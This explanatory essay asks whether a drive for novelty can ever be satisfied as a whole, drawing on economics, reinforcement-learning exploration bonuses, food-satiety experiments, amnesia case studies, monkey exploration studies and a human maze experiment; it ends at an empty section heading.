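# Tiring of the Familiar and Wanting the New: Can a Novelty Drive Be Satisfied as a Whole?

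## Tiring of one thing versus having enough of new things

A novelty drive is a motive that makes reaching new situations rewarding even when they serve no other goal. Psychologists study such drives in animals and people, and engineers build them into artificial agents to make the agents explore. Someone may grow bored with every song they know and still always want new ones. Boredom with a song limits how often they want to hear it, but it does not reduce their interest in songs they have never heard, so it does not limit how many different songs they will want over a lifetime.

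A *state* is any situation, stimulus or place that a creature or agent treats as distinct from others, such as a song, a room or an arrangement of pieces on a board. *Local satiation* is the fall in a state's appeal as that state becomes familiar. *Aggregate demand* is the total novelty an agent would seek across all states and all time. A drive can show strong local satiation and still have unlimited aggregate demand.

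A drive for novelty is narrower than curiosity. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) summarises the work of the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who listed novelty as only one trigger of curiosity, alongside surprise, complexity and incongruity. The same paper describes how designers of artificial agents moved from rewarding whatever surprises an agent to rewarding what the agent is coming to understand. Similarly, *Causality in the human niche* (2025) reports that cognitive scientists now suggest people are motivated more by how fast uncertainty falls than by uncertainty itself. A listener with a pure novelty drive wants the next unheard song, while a curious listener may want to know how songs work, and could stop once they do.

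### Why a limit on each state does not limit the sum

Suppose a state can yield at most c units of reward in total, however often the agent returns to it, and the agent can tell M states apart. The total reward from novelty is then at most c × M. For example, if a listener can get at most 10 units of enjoyment from each song and there are 500 songs, the listener's lifetime total cannot exceed 5,000. If people keep writing new songs forever, the total has no such limit, even though the listener still tires of each song.

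The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), wrote of "an endless variety of wants" with "a limit to each separate want". His law of satiable wants covers only the limit on each want, and it assumes that a person's tastes stay fixed. Marshall used music as an example of how tastes can change, since the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Over a lifetime, listening may therefore increase the demand for new songs even as old ones lose their appeal.

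The ceiling c × M is finite only if M is finite. An endless supply of states can still give a finite total, but only if later states are worth less and less. If each new song gave half the pleasure of the one before, starting from 1 unit, the total would never exceed 2 units. Boredom with old songs does not make each new song less pleasant than the last. That would take something more, such as tiring of novelty itself or a general fullness, like being too full to eat any other dish.

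Even a finite M can be enormous, and its size depends on how finely the agent divides up the world. A panel of 20 light switches has 1,048,576 arrangements. An agent that treats each arrangement as a state and flips one switch a second could see something new at every flip for about 12 days. With 40 switches, it could do so for roughly 35,000 years. An agent that noticed only whether the room was light or dark would have only two states and would run out of new ones at once.

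The other qualification concerns c. Local satiation, as defined above, means only that appeal falls with familiarity, which does not guarantee a cap on what a state can yield. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) measures a state's novelty as the negative logarithm of its share of all the agent's state visits. The reward for a state falls while the agent stays there, but rises again while the agent is elsewhere, because the state's share of visits shrinks. An agent that cycles evenly through four states forever receives about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) at every step, so its total reward is infinite even though M is only 4.

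### Love of variety

Economists have a standard way to model a taste for new things. *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity* (Dixit and Stiglitz, 1977) starts with a shopper who is equally happy with one unit of good A or one unit of good B. If each extra bit of a good is worth less than the bit before, this shopper prefers half a unit of each to a whole unit of either. One version of the model applies a function to the amount consumed of each good and adds up the results. The function, such as the square root, always rises, but ever more slowly. The table shows what happens when a shopper spreads a budget of 100 units evenly over more and more goods.

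| Number of goods | Amount of each | Square root of that amount | Sum of the roots, S | S / (1 + S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.990 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.999 |

Every good has diminishing returns, yet the total return grows without limit as the number of goods grows. This happens because diminishing returns make it better to move on to another good than to take more of the same one.

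In this example, only the number of goods on the list limits how many the shopper chooses. Dixit and Stiglitz attach a fixed set-up cost to each product, so variety uses up resources. If every good in the table cost 1 unit of the budget before the shopper could consume any of it, the best choice would be 50 goods with one unit of each, for a sum of 50. With a budget of 200, the best number would be 100 goods. The shopper stops adding goods because more variety has become too expensive, so a richer shopper chooses more of them.

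The last column of the table converts the sum into a number that is always below 1. It ranks the three baskets in the same order, so a shopper who follows it makes the same choices as before. Economists usually treat such functions only as rankings, so to them the two columns describe the same taste. Although the shopper's total now has an upper limit, the shopper wants more variety just as much as before.

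### Four things that look like having enough

A total reward is bounded if it cannot exceed some number, even if the agent never stops wanting more. The last column of the table is bounded in this sense.

A drive is *satiable* if it can reach a point where further novelty adds nothing. Edward (2022), in *Can Raz consistently suppose that fundamental moral principles are satiable?*, explains that the philosopher Joseph Raz drew a similar distinction for moral principles. A principle is satiable if someone can meet it completely, rather than always being able to satisfy it to a higher degree. For example, Raz thought the principle of making people happy was satiable and the principle of maximising pleasure was not. By this test, a drive is insatiable if its total approaches 1 without ever reaching it.

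Satiation can be permanent or temporary. Someone who wants to see each room of a museum once is permanently satisfied after seeing them all, whereas a meal ends hunger for only a few hours. An artificial need for novelty can also return. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), the agent's need for unseen views builds up again with every step.

A drive can also be as strong as ever but be outweighed by something else. If tea were free, Marshall's tea drinker would have enough with about 30 pounds a year and use no more than that. At two shillings a pound, they buy only 10 pounds, because although they still want more tea, they would rather spend the money on other things. An observer who sees only that they stopped at 10 cannot tell whether they had had enough or the price stopped them. The same problem arises when an animal or a machine stops exploring, and an observer can settle it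 by making exploring easier and seeing whether it starts again.

### What discounting does

Engineers usually train artificial agents with a reward for the task, and sometimes add an *intrinsic reward*, also called an exploration bonus, for novelty or learning. The agent learns to maximise the sum. Most agents also have a *discount factor*, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 due in 100 steps counts for about 0.37 now.

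Discounting puts a ceiling on an agent's total value. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) says discounting is mathematically convenient because the sum stays finite even if the agent runs forever. Suppose an agent earns a bonus of 1 for each new state, nothing for old ones, and reaches a new state at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, its total value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The same factor of 100 appears in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020), where an average reward of 7 per step gives a base value of 700.

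Discounting limits the agent's total reward, but it doesn't make the drive for novelty satiable. After a thousand new states, the discounted value of future rewards is still 100, as it was at the start. If the agent spends one step in an old state and then resumes, it gets 0 plus 0.99 × 100, or 99. So it always does better by going somewhere new.

Discounting can lead an agent to choose a familiar reward over novelty. Suppose each new state gives a reward of 1 but is always 100 steps away, while staying in a familiar spot gives 0.008 per step. Exploring gives more reward over the long run, at 0.01 per step. But an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, choosing at the start of the journey, values exploring at about 0.58 and staying at 0.8, so it stays. Without the familiar spot's reward, it would explore. The effect also depends on how policies are compared. *Optimizing the Long-Term Average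 Reward for Continuing MDPs* (2021) shows that if one averages each policy's discounted value over situations, weighted by how often the policy is in them in the long run, the best policy is also the one with the highest average reward.

### Measuring the drive by the time it takes

Totals are a poor way to compare novelty drives. A change of scale can make an unbounded total bounded without changing behaviour, and discounting bounds almost any total. Average reward per step has its own weakness. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an example in which a machine has an alarm that will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with a display of changing digits and colours. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but leaves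 the display dark. The agent earns a bonus for each observation, which shrinks each time that observation repeats. Whatever the agent does, its total bonus over unlimited time is infinite and its long-run average per step is zero. Neither figure distinguishes an agent that always plays with the display from one that ignores it.

Every novelty drive takes time, so different drives can be compared by their *long-run share of time*. This is the fraction of its steps that an agent spends seeking new states, including the steps it takes to reach them, as the number of steps goes to infinity. The museum visitor's share is zero, because the rooms run out. The discounted agent with no other reward has a share of one. A need that takes 5 steps to satisfy and returns 20 steps later takes a fifth of the agent's time indefinitely. Someone who listens to new music for an hour a day spends about 4% of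 their time on it, and the number of songs they have heard keeps growing.

The total time an agent spends on novelty can grow without limit while its share of the agent's time falls toward zero. Suppose an agent seeks something new only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. After 10,000 steps it has spent 100 of them, or 1%, on novelty, and after a million steps it has spent 1,000, or 0.1%. The agent never stops seeking novelty, but it has nearly all its time free for other things.

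One clear weakness of the measure is that it ignores how long the share takes to reach its limit. The agent with 40 switches has a long-run share of zero, but only after 35,000 years at a share of one. When the number of states is finite but very large, the share over a realistic period is more informative than the limit.

For any novelty drive, we can ask what the agent tires of, what it doesn't tire of, what limits the total amount of novelty it seeks, and what use its remaining curiosity has. The listener tires of each song but not of hearing new ones, and is limited by the supply of songs and the hours in a day. The usefulness of this curiosity is harder to judge, since a lifetime of new songs might teach someone a great deal about music or very little. It is easy to judge in the alarm example, where Viteri and colleagues prove that over any stretch of 64 steps or more, an agent that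 maximises the bonus never inspects the machine. The agent keeps the display running because the display offers more variety, and so passes up its only chance to learn at the start whether the alarm will ever ring.

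## Several dishes at one meal

A diner who can't face another potato may still want dessert, but after enough courses won't want any more food. Psychologists have measured both the limit on a single food and the limit on the whole meal in the laboratory, and the results suggest that the two have different causes.

### Tiring of the food just eaten

*Sensory-specific satiety* is the fall in the pleasantness of a food as someone eats it, relative to foods they have not eaten. It is local satiation with each food treated as a state. The idea came from experiments in which the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls and his colleagues recorded from monkey brain cells that responded to the sight or taste of food. Once a monkey had eaten its fill of one food, the cells responded less to that food but still responded to others, and the monkey still accepted those other foods.

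Rolls, Rolls and colleagues then tried the same thing with people in *Sensory Specific Satiety in Man* (1981). They asked 32 students to taste eight foods, including chicken, walnuts, raisins and bread, and to rate each from +2 (very pleasant) to −2 (very unpleasant). Each student ate one of the foods for lunch until satisfied and then rated all eight again. Two minutes after the meal, the rating of the eaten food had fallen by 0.97 on average, and the ratings of the other seven by 0.27. After 20 minutes the falls were 0.83 and 0.26. The only exception was roast beef, which the four students who ate it liked as much as before.

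In a second experiment, 24 students ate as much as they wanted of either sausages or cheese on crackers. A few minutes later, the researchers gave them an unexpected second course. The 16 students who got the same food again ate 1,394 kilojoules of it (about 330 kilocalories), while the eight who got the other food ate 2,937 (about 700). The more a student's liking for a food had dropped, the less of it they ate. Much of what had felt like fullness therefore applied only to the first food.

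Eating one food also makes similar foods somewhat less appealing. After the students ate sausages, they liked chicken less too, though the drop was smaller than for sausages. So a person offered ten meats has fewer than ten separate states of satiety.

The ratings may exaggerate the effect. Robins-Hobden, French and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding sensory-specific satiety in a snack context*, point out that in some studies liking fell further when people rated several foods before eating than when they rated only one. Some of the fall in liking may come from comparing foods. The students in both experiments rated eight foods before lunch, so the amounts they ate are a safer guide than their ratings.

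### Does variety make a meal bigger?

If people tire of each food separately, they should eat more when a meal has several foods. Barbara Rolls, who was first author on the 1981 paper, and her colleagues tested this in a series of experiments.

| Varied meal | Comparison | Extra eaten with variety |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwiches with four fillings, one after another | One filling throughout | About 33% |
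| Four courses | A single course | 60% |
| Three shapes of the same food | The person's favourite shape | 14% |
| Cream cheese sandwiches in three flavours | The person's favourite flavour | 15% |

The sandwich result comes from *How flavour and appearance affect human feeding*, and the 60% figure from an account of the four-course study in *Sensory specific satiety: More than 'just' habituation?*. People might eat more at a varied meal because it is more likely to include something they especially like. To account for this, the experiments on shape and flavour in *How sensory properties of foods affect human feeding behavior* compared the varied meal with each person's favourite. The effect was smaller but remained, even when only the shape of the food changed.

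Other researchers have had mixed results. Spiegel and Stellar (1990), in *Effects of variety on food intake of underweight, normal-weight and overweight women*, gave 27 women bite-sized spirals of bread with different sandwich fillings. The women ate more when they got three flavours at once, but not when they got them one after another, which is how Rolls and her colleagues had served their sandwiches.

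*Effect of food variety on intake of a meal* (Embling, Pink and colleagues, 2021) pooled 39 comparisons from 30 studies and found that people ate more when a meal was more varied. The pooled effect, measured as Hedges' g, was 0.405 (95% confidence interval 0.259 to 0.552), so the average amounts eaten differed by roughly 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how much people vary). If the amounts people eat follow a bell curve, the average person at the more varied meal eats more than about 66% of people at the less varied one.

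That number is uncertain. The results varied far more between studies than chance would explain, and the reviewers could not account for the differences by age, sex, body weight or type of food. Seventeen of the 37 studies they reviewed had fewer than 30 participants per condition, and only one of the 37 reported that the person measuring the food did not know the study's aims or conditions. Embling and colleagues also think it likely that some studies without an effect went unpublished. Variety probably increases how much people eat at a meal, but the true effect may be smaller than 0.4.

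Whether the effect keeps growing with the size of the menu matters more for aggregate demand. Most of these experiments compared one food with three or four, so they are weak evidence about a buffet of forty. Embling and colleagues suggest there may be a ceiling beyond which more variety no longer makes people eat more, and they call for research on it.

### What ends the meal

As the stomach fills, nerves signal to the brain that it is stretching, and the gut releases hormones that reduce appetite. These signals respond to the amount and content of food in the gut, whatever dish it came from. Food can also make eating less appealing without being tasted. In experiments that Rolls and colleagues describe, 50 grams of glucose made food-related tastes and smells less pleasant even when researchers put it straight into the stomach. Glucose made sugar solutions less pleasant but not salt solutions,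 so the effect was not completely general.

People also stop eating, or don't start again, because they remember having eaten. *Episodic Memory and Appetite Regulation in Humans* describes an experiment that separated memory from the physical effects of food. The researchers showed each of 100 people a bowl holding 300 or 500 millilitres of soup, and secretly added or removed soup while they ate. Some people saw a small portion but ate a large one, or the reverse. Just after the meal, hunger depended on how much they had eaten, but two and three hours later it depended on how much they had seen at the start.

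Reminding people of a recent meal can also reduce how much they eat later. *Cognitive Control of Eating* describes studies in which people ate a fixed lunch and came back two or three hours later for a snack. Those who first recalled that day's lunch ate less of the snack, while recalling the previous day's lunch made no difference. By contrast, people who watch television or play a computer game during a meal tend to snack more afterwards, according to *Interactions between metabolic, reward and cognitive processes in appetite control*.

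### People who cannot remember lunch

In *What Causes Humans to Begin and End a Meal* (1998), Paul Rozin and his colleagues studied two patients with severe amnesia, who remembered almost nothing that had happened more than a minute earlier. On three occasions, they served each patient lunch, then offered a second lunch 10 to 30 minutes after the first was finished. Both patients readily ate the second lunch every time, and they usually started on a third when it was offered after a similar gap. The New Daily's *why some people just keep eating* (2023) adds that two people without amnesia refused a second lunch, and that one patient, 20 minutes after eating much of a third lunch, said he would "go for a walk and get a good meal".

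Researchers had seen something similar in Henry Molaison, known as H.M., who lost most of his ability to form memories after brain surgery for epilepsy. *Hunger, Satiety, and Their Vulnerabilities* (Stevenson and Boutelle, 2024) describes how he rated his hunger before and after meals for six days on a 100-point scale, where higher ratings meant he felt fuller. His ratings stayed at around 50, while all eight people in a comparison group reported feeling fuller after eating. When researchers offered him a second main meal almost immediately after the first, he ate everything but the salad. His rating then rose to 75, the only time it changed after a meal, so he had not lost all sense of fullness.

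In *Sensory-specific satiety is intact in amnesics who eat multiple meals* (2008), Suzanne Higgs and her colleagues studied patients who couldn't remember having eaten and were inclined to eat several meals. The patients' preference for a food they had just eaten still fell in the normal way, so a failure to tire of foods doesn't seem to explain the extra meals. They had lost much of the limit on eating as a whole but kept the limit on each food. One possible explanation is habituation, a weakening of the response to a repeated stimulus, which does not need conscious memory.

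It is less clear why the overall limit fails. Rozin and colleagues proposed that people may refuse more food simply because they know they have just eaten what their culture counts as a complete meal. Higgs and colleagues suggested that amnesic patients may instead have trouble using the body's signals of fullness. Stevenson and Boutelle combine the two ideas, arguing that people learn as children what a full stomach means and that fullness normally suppresses pleasant memories of food. On this account, brain damage can remove the memory of lunch and also make a full stomach reduce appetite less.

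These studies involve very few people. Rozin's team had two patients, the newspaper account mentions two controls, and H.M. was a single case. Many of the known patients also had damage outside the hippocampus, the brain region most closely tied to forming new memories. *Hippocampal-dependent appetitive control is impaired by experimental exposure to a Western-style diet* notes that researchers first blamed H.M.'s eating on damage to his amygdala, a neighbouring region. Later experiments showed that animals with damage only to the hippocampus also had trouble telling hunger from fullness.

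Not every patient overeats. Zuniga, Stevenson and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of hippocampal damage on appetitive control*, studied two more people with hippocampal damage. One ate little at lunch. The other ate as much as the comparison group but wanted the snacks on offer just as much after lunch as before, whereas the comparison group wanted them much less.

If even one patient tires of a food normally without remembering having eaten it, then the tiring does not depend on that memory. But a handful of patients can't show how much memory contributes to appetite in healthy people, and the soup experiment is better evidence on that point. The case for two mechanisms would be stronger if researchers also found the opposite pattern, in someone who gets full but never tires of any particular food. Older adults may offer a hint of this, because Embling and colleagues report that sensory-specific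 satiety seems weaker in them, and poor appetite is a known problem at that age.

### A count of the total

A drive that variety keeps renewing can still have a limit if a second signal rises with every item, whatever its kind. Suppose every dish starts with an appeal of 8, and each serving halves that dish's appeal. Fullness starts at 0 and rises by 1 with each serving of any dish. The eater takes another serving as long as any dish's appeal is greater than their fullness, choosing the most appealing dish each time.

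The eater has two servings when the menu has one dish, four when it has four, and eight when it has eight. A longer menu makes no further difference, because after eight servings fullness has reached the appeal of a dish the eater has never tried. This limit exists only because every serving adds to the same fullness, whichever dish it comes from. If each flavour had its own fullness, every new flavour would start from zero and the limit would disappear.

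Fullness also fades, and how it fades determines how much the eater eats in the long run. If it falls by 1 every hour, the eater can eat at most 8 servings plus one for each hour that passes. Over a long period, that averages out to at most about one serving an hour, however varied the menu. If fullness instead falls by a tenth of its current level every hour, a varied menu that keeps it at about 8 lets the eater have about 0.8 servings an hour, while a dull menu that keeps it at 2 allows only 0.2. The count still sets a limit, but variety permanently increases how much the eater eats.

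Rats seem closer to the second pattern. *Barbara Rolls and Sensory Specific Satiety and Variety* (Hetherington, 2020), an interview with Rolls, discusses rats that ate more on a varied diet throughout a seven-week study and gained weight. Embling and colleagues found only four studies in people that varied food across meals instead of within one, and the pooled result from three of them was too uncertain to show the direction of the effect.

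### Is there a fullness for novelty?

Engineers can give a machine a need for novelty that is satisfied for a while after a certain amount, but it is unclear whether people have one. *The psychological basis of reductions in food desire during satiety* lists food, drink, sex and narcotics as examples of things people and animals want less just after having them, but does not include novelty. Novelty can even work against satiety in laboratory animals. According to *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*, animals that press a lever for a reward gradually slow down during a session, but a different or unexpected reward can revive their pressing even when it makes them fuller.

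People could in principle keep a count of new experiences in memory, as they do with meals. But they know roughly what a complete lunch is, and there is no equivalent portion of novelty. A museum visitor who has seen ten new rooms has no particular reason to refuse the eleventh. Visitors usually stop because of sore feet, hunger or closing time, which would also stop someone who was walking around the same room again and again.

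An experiment could test whether novelty has its own limit. Researchers would give people several hours of new experiences of many kinds, then offer a choice between something new of yet another kind and a familiar activity that takes the same effort. If both had become less attractive by the same amount, tiredness would be the likely cause. If only the new thing had become less attractive, that would be evidence of such a limit.

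## Whether curiosity runs down in monkeys and people

Researchers can't measure novelty the way they can weigh the food a person has eaten, but they can time how long a monkey or a person keeps looking for new things and see what makes them stop.

### Monkeys at a door

In 1950 the American psychologist Harry Harlow reported that monkeys learned to undo mechanical puzzles without getting food for it. Robert Butler, who worked with Harlow at the University of Wisconsin, then used a view as the reward. A figure in Macmillan's textbook material, *Brain Maintenance*, describes how monkeys in dimly lit quarters quickly learned to solve puzzles or perform other tricks to reach a door that looked out into the next room. A toy train was a strong incentive, stronger than a bowl of fruit, so the monkeys were probably not just hoping for a meal. The figure draws on Butler and Harlow's 1954 paper, *Persistence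 of Visual Exploration in Monkeys*.

Humphrey (1972), in *'Interest' and 'pleasure'*, let monkeys choose between pairs of things to look at, such as coloured light, photographs and films. Their choices depended separately on pleasure, which came from qualities such as colour and brightness, and on interest, which came largely from how much information the stimulus carried. Interest faded rapidly if the stimulus didn't change.

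These results are consistent with each other if the view through the door keeps changing as people walk past and objects move. Each slightly different scene then counts as a separate state by the definition used so far, so a monkey can tire of each scene while still wanting to open the door.

However, the monkeys at the door are weak evidence that the demand for novelty has no limit. They lived in dim quarters with little else to look at, so they may have been unusually eager for something new. A monkey in a forest might open the same door less often. Laboratory sessions are also short compared with a monkey's life.

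Sheldon (1969) pointed out that many field studies, and some laboratory studies, found that animals avoid novelty more often than they seek it. To reconcile this with evidence that animals seek novelty, several theorists had proposed that each animal has a preferred level of novelty, and that its response depends on how new the thing is.

A preferred level of strangeness limits how strange the next thing can be, but not how many new things an animal will want over time. Suppose a monkey likes objects that are slightly stranger than those it knows. After it has handled one, an object that would have frightened it last week may seem only slightly strange, and the monkey approaches that one too. It may never run out of things to approach, even if it only approaches things that are slightly strange to it.

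### A maze with fifty random pictures

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how long people keep exploring when it no longer helps them. Each participant saw a picture with three disks under it, and clicking a disk brought up another picture. There were 58 ordinary pictures and three prize pictures, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Participants had to reach a prize five times. They knew that all three prizes existed, but not how many pictures there were or how they connected.

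Six of the pictures formed a path to a prize, and two were traps whose only exit led back to the start. At the fourth picture on the path, one disk led to a picture drawn at random from a set of 50. From any of those 50, two disks led to another random picture and the third always led back to the path.

The researchers rigged the maze so that the path practically always ended at the same prize. The chance of reaching either of the others was about one in 100 million, and none of the random pictures led directly to a prize. For each participant, the computer randomly set the value of the prize at the end of the path at 2, 3 or 4 francs. Participants who found the 4-franc prize had no financial reason to search further, while those who found the 2-franc prize had a good reason, although they had almost no chance of finding a better one.

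The analysis covered 57 people with an average age of 24, of whom 21 had the 2-franc prize, 19 the 3-franc prize and 17 the 4-franc prize. People with less valuable prizes searched longer before returning to the prize and spent more of their time among the random pictures. But some people with the 4-franc prize still went back to the random pictures.

In the 2-franc group, searches did not get shorter with practice. The data from the second to fifth searches were 3.7 times as likely if search length had no trend as if it had one. That is moderate evidence from 21 people, and four searches are too few to reveal a slow decline.

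Most participants knew much of the route. At the end, the researchers gave them some of the pictures on paper and asked them to draw the connections. At least 75% of participants correctly drew each link on the way from the traps to the last picture before the prize, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole route.

The researchers also left six people out of the analysis. Two had not finished. The other four, three of them from the 4-franc group, had taken more than three times their group's average number of actions after the first search. The researchers treated this as a sign of inattention, but it could also be a sign of unusual curiosity. If so, the published results understate how long people will explore with nothing to gain.

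The supply of 50 pictures was limited but nearly endless for such a short experiment. A person drawing pictures at random would see about 43 of the 50 in 100 draws, and would need about 225 draws on average to see them all. The median participant took fewer than 100 actions per search and spent only some of them on random pictures, so many people may still have been finding new ones near the end. The experiment therefore can't show what people do once they have seen every picture.

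### Novelty, surprise or learning?

The researchers tried to work out what drew people to the random pictures by comparing their choices with those of simulated agents. Novelty seekers get an intrinsic reward for reaching states they have rarely visited, surprise seekers for unexpected outcomes, and information seekers for *information gain*, which here means how much an observation changes the agent's estimates of where each disk leads.

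The novelty, surprise and information rewards can look the same at first and differ later. If an agent stays among the 50 random pictures and sees them equally often, its novelty reward for each picture settles at about 3.9 (the natural logarithm of 50), for the same reason that an agent cycling through four states keeps earning 1.39. The surprise reward also settles at about 3.9, because no amount of experience makes a random draw predictable. The information reward falls towards zero, because after enough draws the agent has a good estimate of how likely each picture is, and another draw barely changes it.

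Modirshanechi and colleagues ran 500 simulated agents of each kind through the maze. The prizes gave the agents no reward, so only the intrinsic reward guided them.

| Explorer | Median actions to find the first prize | Search length from second to fifth search |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeker | 57 | Fell |
| Novelty seeker | 68 | Rose |
| Surprise seeker | 74 | Rose |
| Agent clicking at random | 236 | Stayed the same |

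Each of the three intrinsic rewards greatly helped in finding the first prize, but their effects differed afterwards. By the fifth search, more than half of the surprise seekers were still stuck among the random pictures when the researchers stopped the simulation after 3,000 actions.

People's searches did not shorten as the information seeker's did, or lengthen as the novelty seeker's did. The researchers then built fuller versions of the agents, which also sought the prizes and gradually forgot what they had seen. They fitted these agents to two-thirds of the participants and tested them on the remaining third, repeating this until each participant had been in the test group once. The novelty seeker predicted people's choices best, followed by the information seeker.

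*Novelty drives human exploration even when it is suboptimal* (2023), a poster on the 2-franc group, reports that the adjusted novelty seeker also reproduced the flat pattern. The average correlation between its search length and search number was −0.05, compared with 0.09 for people.

This is reasonable evidence against a drive that stops as soon as it has learned what there is to learn. But the adjusted novelty seeker has 27 parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues describe their models as ways of summarising the data and don't claim that people's minds work like them. The model picked the right disk out of three slightly more than 40% of the time in the first search and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing.

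It is also unclear whether people wanted new pictures for their own sake. *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study by the same group, also found that novelty seeking explained people's choices better than the alternatives. The researchers noted that visiting unfamiliar places is a natural way to look for a hidden reward, and that people asked to draw an accurate map might do better to seek uncertainty. The 2-franc group may therefore have sought novelty as a way to find money. The people who kept exploring after finding the 4-franc prize are better evidence for a novelty drive, but they belong to a group of 17.

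Other experiments support other motives. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, list studies in which surprise, information gain or the rate of learning described people's behaviour well, and suggest that the best description may depend on the experiment. In one of these studies, *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022), people received minimal instructions and no external rewards. People driven by learning progress should leave a stimulus once they can learn nothing more from it, so they would eventually leave the 50 random pictures, while people driven by novelty might not.

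### What continued exploring is good for

Returning to random pictures may be useful in a world that changes, though it looks like a waste of time in a maze that never does. Gruaz and colleagues point out that an animal that explored everywhere once and then settled in one corner could miss any food that later appeared elsewhere. They simulated agents in many artificial environments. With few exceptions, seeking information gain was best for discovering every state and for learning how the environment worked. Seeking novelty was best for visiting all states evenly. A combination of the two did nearly as well as possible on all three measures and also collected external rewards well.

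*What Can AI Learn from Human Exploration?* (Du, Kosoy and colleagues, 2023) compared adults, children and artificial agents in Crafter, an open-ended computer game. Among people and among agents with intrinsic rewards, those that explored more successfully scored higher on measures such as information gain. All the agents scored significantly worse than adults on these measures, and the gap was largest for information gain.

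This does not necessarily conflict with the maze, where novelty described people better than information gain did. In a game where new places usually hold something worth knowing, a person who simply goes to new places will learn a lot, even if learning isn't the motive. The maze's random pictures separate the two motives, because a person can keep finding new pictures when there is almost nothing left to learn.

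Some of the children talked to themselves as they played Crafter. In a preliminary analysis, those who stated more goals scored higher on empowerment, a measure of how many different outcomes a player's actions can bring about. Setting goals may therefore make exploring more efficient by guiding curiosity towards places where there is more to do.

### Childhood to adulthood

Exploration seems to decline over a lifetime, but the cause may not be a loss of curiosity. *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments* reports that adolescents choose more randomly than adults, which could explain why they seek more novelty. It cites research by Giron and colleagues showing that choices become less random from childhood to adulthood. Children try many options early on, then settle on those that have been most rewarding.

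A fall in randomness can change behaviour without changing what a person wants. Many models of choice, including those in the maze study, assume that people are more likely to pick the more attractive option, and a single number sets how reliably they do so. If one option is worth 1 unit and another is worth 0, the person picks the better one 73% of the time when this number is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 3.

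Suppose a child and an adult value the options equally, but the child chooses more randomly. If the unfamiliar option is the less attractive one, the child tries it 27% of the time and the adult 5%, so the adult seems less curious. If it is the more attractive one, the child picks it 73% of the time and the adult 95%, so the adult seems more curious. How often people try new things therefore can't show whether the appetite for novelty fell with age. Researchers would have to estimate the attraction of novelty separately from the randomness of choice.

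An older person may also gain less from a discovery because they have less time left to enjoy it. Suppose a first visit to a new café is on average 2 units less enjoyable than a visit to the usual one, but there is a one in ten chance that every later visit will be 1 unit better. Someone with 100 café visits ahead gains 10 units on average from trying the new café, which outweighs the 2 units lost. Someone with 10 visits ahead gains only 1 unit on average, so they do better staying with the usual café, even though they may be just as curious about the new one.

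### Does an answer end a question or start more?

Two theories of curiosity differ on what happens when someone finds out what they wanted to know. In 1994 the economist George Loewenstein proposed the *information-gap theory*, in which curiosity is a feeling of deprivation that arises when a person notices a gap between what they know and what they want to know. Filling the gap ends the curiosity, much as a meal ends hunger. The desire to fill a gap can be strong. Gruaz and colleagues mention a study in which adults risked an electric shock to learn the secret of a magic trick.

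Knowing more can make a gap in knowledge feel more pressing. Loewenstein's example is a person learning the capitals of the 50 American states. Someone who knows three is likely to see them as an achievement, while someone who knows 47 is more likely to think about the three they are missing. Curiosity rises as the list nears completion and stops once it is complete.

In 2022, the psychologist Kou Murayama described a feedback process in which getting an answer is rewarding, and the reward makes the person value further information on the subject. The new knowledge also lets them notice new gaps in what they know. Someone who learns why the Moon has phases may then wonder why there isn't an eclipse every month.

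The two accounts are compatible, since an answer can close one gap and open others. Total demand depends on r, the average number of new questions each answer opens. If r is 0, one question leads to one answer and curiosity about the subject ends. If r is 0.5, the first question leads to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2 questions in all, and if r is 0.9 it leads to 10. The drive can be satisfied in all three cases, but it takes five times as long at 0.9 as at 0.5.

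If r is more than 1, questions tend to accumulate faster than the person can answer them. If r is 1.2, someone who starts with one question and answers 100 will have about 21 left. Each answer still satisfies the person's curiosity about that question, but they stop only because they run out of time or turn to something else.

Probably r varies with the subject. Learning a list of capitals raises few new questions, while learning a science may raise many. As someone gets closer to the limits of what they can understand, r can also fall. Neither theory gives a number for r, so neither settles whether a person's curiosity as a whole could run out.

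### Limits inside and outside the drive

A drive has an internal limit if getting enough of what it seeks would end the seeking. Learning has such a limit wherever there is a fixed amount to learn, as the information seekers in the maze illustrate. Novelty seeking has an internal limit for each state. The monkey and maze experiments showed no sign of a limit on novelty seeking as a whole, but they were too short to rule one out.

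There is better evidence that curiosity is limited from outside. In the maze, the researchers varied only the value of the prize that people already had, and people with a better prize explored less. They stopped because something else was worth more to them, like Marshall's tea drinker when tea is expensive. In *Curiosity and the dynamics of optimal exploration*, Poli, O'Reilly and colleagues (2024) give a general account in which people have to balance curiosity against other drives, such as safety and hunger.

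Mental capacity may set another limit. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* starts from the hypothesis that people usually approach what they are unsure about, but avoid it when their overall uncertainty is highest, because they can only handle so much at once. Someone overloaded in this way may look as if their curiosity is satisfied. A rest would help to tell the two apart, because an overloaded person should start exploring again afterward, while someone who has learned everything they wanted to know should not.

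## Lottery winners, skydivers and the search for more

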